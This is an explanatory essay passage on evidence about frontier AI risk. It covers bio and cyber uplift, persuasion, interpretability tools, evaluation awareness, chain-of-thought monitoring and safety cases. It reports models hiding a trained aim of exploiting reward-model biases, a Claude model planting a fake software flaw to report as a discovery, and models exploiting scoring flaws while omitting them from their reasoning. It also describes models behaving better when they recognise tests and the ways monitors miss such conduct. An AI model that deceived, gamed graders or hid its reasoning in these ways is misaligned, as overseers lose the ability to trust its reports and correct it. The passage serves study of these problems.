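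Hong and colleagues had suggested that part of the problem was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by doing or watching. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another cause. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect, but the conversations alone can't show how well beginners would carry out the better instructions.

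*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Other barriers remain. Participants in the trial had an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they did not have to combine the steps into one project. Someone making a weapon would have to get the laboratory and materials and combine the steps, probably in secret.

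Anthropic's assessment is more worrying than the trial. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company treated the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) as reached, but not the higher one (CB-2), which concerns novel weapons. It also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two findings are compatible because the trial studied beginners using models about a year older. A skilled team may gain more than a beginner from the same model because it can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

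Experts disagree about how far this has changed the overall danger. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek account of the newspaper's reporting. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he expected a sudden advance in biology like the one Mythos made in hacking, and possibly a real bioweapon incident within a year. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a bioweapons project on its own.

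Endy is more concerned about models built specifically for biology. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that such models had helped design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. The article notes that a relatively lightweight model can do this with the right data. Some of the biological risk may therefore depend less on scaling than the serious-harm premise implies.

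### Persuasion

A model could do harm through persuasion without a laboratory or a flaw in a computer system. In their June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than changes in stated opinion because people had to give up money. A model can also hold many conversations at once.

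Raising money isn't itself harmful, though, and the result doesn't show how well models would persuade people who had been warned to expect manipulation. It matters mainly for threat models in which an AI system talks someone into giving it access or ignoring a warning, but an engineer guarding a server has more reason to be suspicious than someone deciding whether to donate.

### Defenders and self-grading

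Defenders can use the same models as attackers. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study from AISI, describes how AISI's engineers used leading models to look for security mistakes in their own research platform. Safeguards can hinder this work, because models often refuse defenders' requests as well as attackers'. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a less restricted model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). If defenders get new models first and use them well, they can fix many flaws before attackers find them.

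Their head start may be short. AISI tested an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, and found it four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber ability. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the newer gap holds, models that match GPT-6 Astra could be free to download between January and April 2027. Organisations may need longer than that to secure old systems, and the NCSC now advises them to deal with flaws within hours.

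Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology. Information that helps someone make a weapon can also help others make a vaccine, but a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software update. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within about 100 days of its detection.

Sceptics also object that developers grade their own models. A company has a reason to decide that a model falls below a threshold that would delay its release. OpenAI, however, gave Astra a more serious grade than Irregular's results alone seemed to justify, and AISI's later tests supported OpenAI's view. A high grade is not automatically trustworthy either, because a company might benefit from making its model look extraordinarily powerful.

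Companies grading their own models is a bigger problem in biology, where outsiders have less evidence of their own. Anthropic itself made the CB-1 and CB-2 judgements. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, although the researchers registered their main analysis in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

### From serious to existential harm

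There is strong evidence that scaled-up systems can damage single organisations. The evidence that they can cause mass casualties is suggestive, and rests mainly on the knowledge models contain and on developers' own judgements. None of these experiments tested whether models can cause harm on a civilisational scale, and more successes of the same kind would not show that they can. A model that can break into one company may be able to break into a thousand, but most of those companies could restore their systems from backups.

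Existential harm also has to be permanent. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 50 and 100 million people, and humanity recovered. Hendrycks and colleagues think an engineered pandemic could be worse, because someone could design a pathogen to be deadlier and more contagious than natural ones. But the laboratory trial and the tests of biological knowledge didn't measure whether AI could help anyone design such a pathogen, or whether the survivors would be unable to rebuild.

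The cyber results are more relevant to loss of control, because a system that escaped its developers would probably need to break into other computers. They weaken the argument that AI systems are not capable enough to be dangerous. But in these tests, people told the models to attack and could shut down the simulated network at any time, so the results don't show whether a system would try to escape or could resist a shutdown.

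## What researchers can and cannot explain about a model's internals

Tests of a model's abilities reveal little about what it would do unasked. Interpretability research tries to fill this gap by explaining a model's behaviour through its internal computations. It has produced striking results since 2025 but still explains only a small part of what any leading model does.

### What exactly is unknown

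Developers know how they arranged the network's layers, how they trained it and the value of every weight. They can also record every number the network calculates while it answers a question. But they cannot explain which of those calculations produce a given behaviour, or why.

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", its developers can list the billions of multiplications and additions that produced the answer. But the list doesn't show whether the model retrieved a fact about France, matched a common phrase or did both, so it doesn't help them predict how the model will handle an unusual wording. An explanation would identify the few steps that matter and let developers predict how changing one of them would affect the answer.

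Companies often hide a model's design and weights from outsiders, but open-weight models such as Qwen 3.6 27B are also hard to explain. Even developers with full access to a model have this difficulty. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines the internals of one of Anthropic's own models, describes the mechanisms behind language models' abilities as mostly unknown.

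Opacity is also different from randomness. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because its software picks each word at random, using the probabilities that the network assigns. If a developer sets the software to always pick the most likely word, the answers become far more repeatable but no easier to explain.

Language models are hard to explain mainly because a single number inside one usually has no plain meaning. Their size slows the work too, but a telephone directory with a billion entries would still be easy to understand, because every entry has a plain meaning.

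### Superposition

While a network processes text, each of its units (neurons) passes on a number, called its activation. Most neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes the network much harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one thing, such as Texas or the French language. This is probably because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activations across many neurons. Researchers call these directions features.

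A network with only two neurons can illustrate this. Suppose it has to represent three features: A for Texas, B for French text and C for rhyme. It can store them as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Researchers can read how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the results. When only A is active, the reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are each −0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and it occurs because three features have to fit into two dimensions.

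| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative readings to zero, it recovers any single active feature perfectly. When two features are active, it recovers both at half strength, and when three are active, it recovers none. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about one in 3,400 cases.

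The table also shows why looking at one neuron is misleading. The first neuron's activation is 1 for Texas and −0.5 for either French or rhyme, so it responds to all three, and its activation is the same for the last two. Real networks have far more dimensions. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically interfere by only about 0.03, so a network can store a great many features with little confusion between them. But there is no record of which directions the network uses, so researchers have to discover them.

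### How sparse autoencoders extract features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. It is an autoencoder because it learns to reproduce its own input, and sparse because it may use only a few features at a time. The standard procedure is as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. Each record is a list of numbers, *x*.
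2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f* = max(0, *W*<sub>e</sub>*x* + *b*). Each entry in *f* is the strength of one candidate feature, and the formula sets negative values to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features: *x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*f* + *c*. Each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts *W*<sub>e</sub>, *W*<sub>d</sub>, *b* and *c* to make |*x* − *x̂*|<sup>2</sup> + *λ*Σ*f*<sub>*i*</sub> as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers choose *λ* to set the balance between them.
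5. People, or another AI model, read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

The reconstruction is rarely exact. In the two-neuron network, for example, when A and B are both active, the simple reading gives each a strength of 0.5. Rebuilding the activations from those strengths produces (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), so half of the signal is missing. In a real model, the missing part could be noise or something important, and researchers can't tell which from the autoencoder.

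Labelling features also takes judgement. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found responds mainly to law and government in Texas, a detail that is irrelevant to some prompts and essential to others. An autoencoder may split what the model treats as one concept into several features. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

### Tracing one answer

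Features show what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. For that, Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influence which others on a single prompt. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, in five steps:

1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. Instead of rebuilding activations, it imitates what the model's neurons do with them. The result is a replacement model made of more readable parts.
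2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without trying to explain them.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer.
4. They removed the features and connections that contributed little, then grouped the remaining features by meaning.
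5. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested it by suppressing or adding features in the original model. They fixed the labels and groups before looking at the results.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" first examines a model that correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

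The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated a group that prompts the model to name a capital. The two routes met in features that favour the word "Austin". A more direct shortcut operated alongside them. If this account is right, changing one step should change the answer in a predictable way, and it did:

| Change inside the original model | What the model then produced |
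|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, as expected from the graph. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

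The researchers were surprised to find that the model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. They had expected it to improvise until it reached the line's end. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to build the line towards "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, planting a chosen word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. So a model can settle on a later part of its output before anything in the text reveals it.

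Another case shows why researchers can't simply ask a model how it works. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one route to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model learns to add and separately learns to produce explanations like those people write, so its explanation may not match its method. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had reason to doubt that users would soon learn a system's "true reasons".

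The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even then, it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published cases are a biased sample because the team chose ones that worked. Reading a graph usually takes a trained person one to two hours, and testing it can take longer.

The method also copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain how the model forms them. In one case about opposites, a crucial step changed where the model directed its attention, which the graph could not show. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to explain some attention patterns, but many questions about attention remain open.

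### Reading unspoken words

A cheaper method appeared in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>

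Here *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at layer *ℓ* for one token, and *h*<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a slight change in *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> alters *h*<sub>final</sub>. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to individual prompts. To read a new state, researchers multiply it by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> and apply the model's own final step, which turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The readout is the tokens with the highest scores.

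For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the hidden intermediate step changed the answer to match 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

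Swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8". This makes it less likely that the "spider" swap changed the answer directly because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8".

The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of a model's state that a few of these word directions can reproduce. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it with the small share of brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it influenced reasoning much more than its size suggests. For 90 two-step questions, the team built a separate representation of each intermediate step and split it into a part inside the J-space and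 a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the outside part.

The same research shows that the lens can miss much of the information a model uses. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space of a model reading a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. In another test, a model wrapped its lines at roughly the right length, though no number for the length appeared in the lens until someone asked for it. In both cases, the model clearly used the information by a route the lens doesn't cover.

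Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. His assessment appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The replication matters because Nanda works for a competitor and used a model that anyone can inspect. However, on some of the Qwen prompts he checked, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the objection about "spider" and "8" may still apply to some cases.

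Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm that calculates them. The lens mainly finds the variables. It can show that a model represents "spider" internally, but not how the model computed that from "spins webs".

### Searching for hidden aims

The most valuable safety use of these tools would be to find an aim that a model conceals. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created a test case by training a model to exploit known biases in the software that scores answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this aim from users. Teams of auditors then tried to discover the aim, with or without access to the model's internals.

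Researchers later found traces of the aim inside this model. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the scoring biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. They had expected the features to activate only when a bias was relevant. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even to neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens, an older technique, did not reveal either word in the model with the aim.

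These results are encouraging, but both teams already knew what the model was hiding, and that aim was unusually easy to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues used their knowledge of it to choose the two words they counted. An auditor of a new model would face a long list of words for every layer and token without knowing which mattered.

The lens has also been informative about ordinary models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in some software, planted a false one and prepared to report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its approach and "fake" as it began the edit, before the model had written any word suggesting deception.

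But "fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and recognised them as a trick. Here the word reflected suspicion of someone else's deception, not a plan to deceive. The readout is a list of separate words, without the grammar that would show who is deceiving whom. Someone monitoring for "fake" would flag both cases and have to read the context to tell them apart. The lens also works one token at a time, so an idea that needs several tokens may appear in pieces or not at all.

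Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations that investigators had not considered, but he also expects many false alarms and doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important. He says "basically no existing interpretability technique" meets that standard. Gurnee and colleagues themselves warn that a bad behaviour might become automatic with enough practice and bypass the J-space, much as the Spanish writing did.

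### Whether understanding can keep pace

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and more than a dozen other organisations set out the problems that remain unsolved. Researchers disagree about whether understanding of models can improve fast enough to matter.

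There is no good way to measure whether understanding of models is keeping up with their capabilities. METR can estimate how quickly the tasks that models complete are getting longer, but nobody has an equivalent scale for how much of a model people understand. Attribution graphs gave insight on a quarter of prompts in 2025, and 70% of swaps succeeded in 2026, but these figures can't be treated as a trend because they measure different things on different kinds of prompt.

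One reason for optimism is that the Jacobian lens takes little computation. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, and their features still need labels. The lens requires only one calculation per layer, and Nanda reports that it works well with as few as ten short prompts, so it is practical even for the largest models. The swaps also worked at least as well in the larger Claude models as in the smallest. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, so more capable models may be more orderly in some respects.

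Lindsey and colleagues also expect AI to help propose explanations and test them automatically, so progress that makes models more capable could speed up the study of them. They believe the field can meet the challenge, but they expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to guess in advance. They call the remaining gaps "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful system is under control.

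Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, takes the most pessimistic position, that a manageable theory of a large neural network is impossible even in principle. He argues that engineers trust a machine because a simple theory predicts how it will behave in untested cases. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking them up in a vast table of unknown origin. Even if it gets 120 test questions right, nobody can conclude that it will get the next one right, because there is no rule behind the table. A theory of a neural network would likewise be a catalogue of billions of weights, usable only by running the network. Worden thinks even a superintelligent AI could not find a simpler one.

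His argument assumes that no shorter description of a network exists, and the evidence is partly against this. Claude adds using a rule that applies in very different settings, which Worden's table lacks. The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 also helps the model predict the year in a journal citation, by adding the volume number to a year linked with the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for two final 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the final 8 in 9 + 9 = 18.

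Such rules don't yet cover enough to be a theory of the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one word direction could serve many different calculations. Changing "France" to "China" changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent together, but across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right answer only 76 times. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, about half the trials, which is still too unreliable for an engineer to certify a machine.

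Worden is therefore wrong that networks have no discoverable structure, but right that nobody can currently give a general guarantee from their internals. An investigator who wants to know why a model planted a false flaw needs only a good lead, which current tools can sometimes supply. The lack of a guarantee matters more to a developer who wants to show that a model has no hidden aim, because that requires a method that would find such an aim if it existed.

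Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that an inspection would detect such an aim 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls only to 7.7%. If the inspection could detect 95% of such aims, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how often current tools would detect a real hidden aim, but they show why Lindsey and colleagues think a clean result from their method should reassure a developer only slightly.

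## How far outside testing can make up for limited understanding

It would matter much less that a model's internals offer no guarantee if developers could show through outside testing that the model behaves well. People often accept this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and nobody can yet fully explain how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Employers hire people without knowing how their brains work. If testing works as well for AI, the opacity premise could be true and still give little reason for alarm.

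### When a good record is enough

A drug trial is informative because a tablet acts on the body the same way whether or not a researcher is watching. The patients in the trial resemble later patients reasonably well, and regulators can withdraw the drug if a rare side effect emerges afterwards.

Trust in people is a closer comparison, since a job applicant knows that an interview is a test. Employers allow for this with references, probation periods and audits. They also start with a good idea of what people want and fear, and one dishonest employee can usually do only limited damage. But AI developers often replace a model within months, before it has much of a track record. Thousands of copies with the same weights may also run at once, so a situation that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too.

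Testers have some advantages that drug companies lack. They can run a model through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and erase its memory between attempts. For a model that sorts customers' emails, realistic tests and occasional checks by staff are probably enough, because the tasks are short and people can correct the mistakes. The comparison with medicine gets weaker as tasks become longer and more varied, and it is weakest where a single failure would be irreversible.

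### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails each test with unknown probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
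|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are not enough to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 300 times in a million uses. The true failure rate may be far below that upper bound, or even zero.

Models do behave oddly at rates this low. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examines "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a check of 10,000 turns would have a one-in-20 chance of missing it. The rate was about 0.01% in a sample of OpenAI's internal programming conversations,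 and a check of 10,000 turns there would miss it more than a third of the time.

The 3/*n* rule also gives too low an upper bound for most real test sets, because their tests are rarely independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, and the model reacts the same way to every rewording, the 10,000 results provide only as much information as 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then 3% instead of 0.03%.

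Tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in real use, so OpenAI recommends that tests match the variety and length of real tasks. Testing ought to improve this way, but this works only if people survive the first failure and can learn from it.

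### Evaluation awareness

A language model, unlike a tablet, can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share *s* of *n* tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *s*) tests then provide any information, so the upper bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *s*)).

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure but recognises 20% of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 300 in a million to 375. If it recognises 90%, the bound rises to 3,000 in a million, and if it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. Moderate awareness is therefore tolerable unless the tests the model recognises are also the ones most likely to make it fail, which is a real possibility because scenarios likely to make a model misbehave can look contrived.

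A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". These thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced them to capabilities training that o3 went through before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model was not calling every test an alignment test.

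Researchers suspect that reasoning about the grader helps models score well across many tasks. If so, training could keep producing it without anyone intending to. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since in one scenario the model reasoned about the grader more and more often while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

Recognising a test doesn't always lead a model to behave better. In many of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios, misbehaviour stayed common even as metagaming increased. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that evaluation awareness has not yet invalidated most test results.

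That defence may already be weakening. In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* tested two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. When a single added line identified the environment as a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% of runs to 53%, while the newer Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. Someone who saw only the labelled version would have underestimated the newer model's cheating almost fivefold. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

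System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, also describe growing awareness of being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects later versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models can't establish that. Developers have already lost some evidence because of this awareness, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

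Counting how often a model mentions being tested probably underestimates its awareness, since it can distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this distinction in six models using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. Given one random test prompt and one random real prompt, the probe at each model's best layer rated the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

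A probe might only be detecting the stilted style of test prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that the internal signals persisted when the researchers rewrote the prompts, which makes style a less likely explanation. It also distinguishes recognising a test from acting differently because of it, and warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which was measured.

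Researchers may be able to suppress a model's reaction to being tested. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. They had planted the behaviour themselves, though, so they knew what to correct. The method also requires access to the model's internals and some understanding of them, so it can't replace that understanding.

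### What a chain of thought can and cannot show

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is another source of evidence. It is part of the model's behaviour, but it can also reveal some of the internal process behind an answer, because the model uses it partly as scratch paper. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so when a problem has too many steps to solve in one pass, the model tends to write down intermediate results. But it doesn't have to mention everything that influenced its answer.

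In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, it had very probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

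In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but they mentioned it less than 2% of the time in five of the six set-ups.

These results show that a chain of thought is not a full account of why a model did something. They are weaker evidence that it is useless for catching misbehaviour, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning, and a model probably needs its chain of thought more for a long plan. So it helps to distinguish faithfulness, or how accurately the text reports what produced the answer, from monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

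A model that usually leaves a shortcut out of its chain of thought can still reveal it over many attempts. If it mentions the shortcut 25% of the time and uses it 20 times, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one chain of thought reveals it. If it mentions the shortcut only 2% of the time, the chance is 33%. Reading chains of thought is therefore a good way to find a common habit if the omissions are independent, but it is likely to miss something the model does only once.

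Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for keeping models' reasoning readable in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The researchers came from rival companies and independent organisations, and Gizmodo notes that they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They argued that hard tasks can require a model to reason in text that people can read, which gives monitors a chance to spot bad intentions before the model acts. They also expected this opportunity to be "fragile", because more reinforcement learning could make the text less readable and new designs could let models reason without words.

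Developers could also damage the evidence by rewarding chains of thought for looking good, because a model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI tries to avoid this but discovered that automated graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign of serious damage. Still, the accident shows that a company can break its own policy against the practice without knowing it.

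Better behaviour after safety training can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave o3 a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of the capability training they studied and the model's release, its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

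Readers may also misunderstand the reasoning that a model does write out. During the same capability training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be overseeing or grading it. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this.

OpenAI had described models' poor control over their own reasoning as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, but its later *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra. Written reasoning is still valuable even when it is incomplete, because if a model writes that it is about to fake a result, investigators know where to look. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI credits monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. An innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as models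 gain more control over what they write.

### What a safety case would have to show

Since tests, monitoring and interpretability all have gaps, developers have begun looking for ways to combine them. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommended borrowing the practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case for "a given context", so a case for a customer-service chatbot would not cover the same model once it controls a company's servers.

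*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) outlines how a developer could argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that other controls would stop it. Rapid gains in capability weaken the first two arguments, so developers then have to rely more on controls and on evidence about what the model tends to do.

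OpenAI made its own proposal on 28 September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, describe the main guidelines:

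- Developers clean up training tasks so that they do not reward cheating, and keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.
- They track how often a model recognises tests, and set levels at which training cannot go ahead.
- They repeatedly attack their own containment systems to find and close gaps.
- They monitor the model live, store its records where nobody can alter them, and pause the run automatically if staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert in time.
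- Several senior managers review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.

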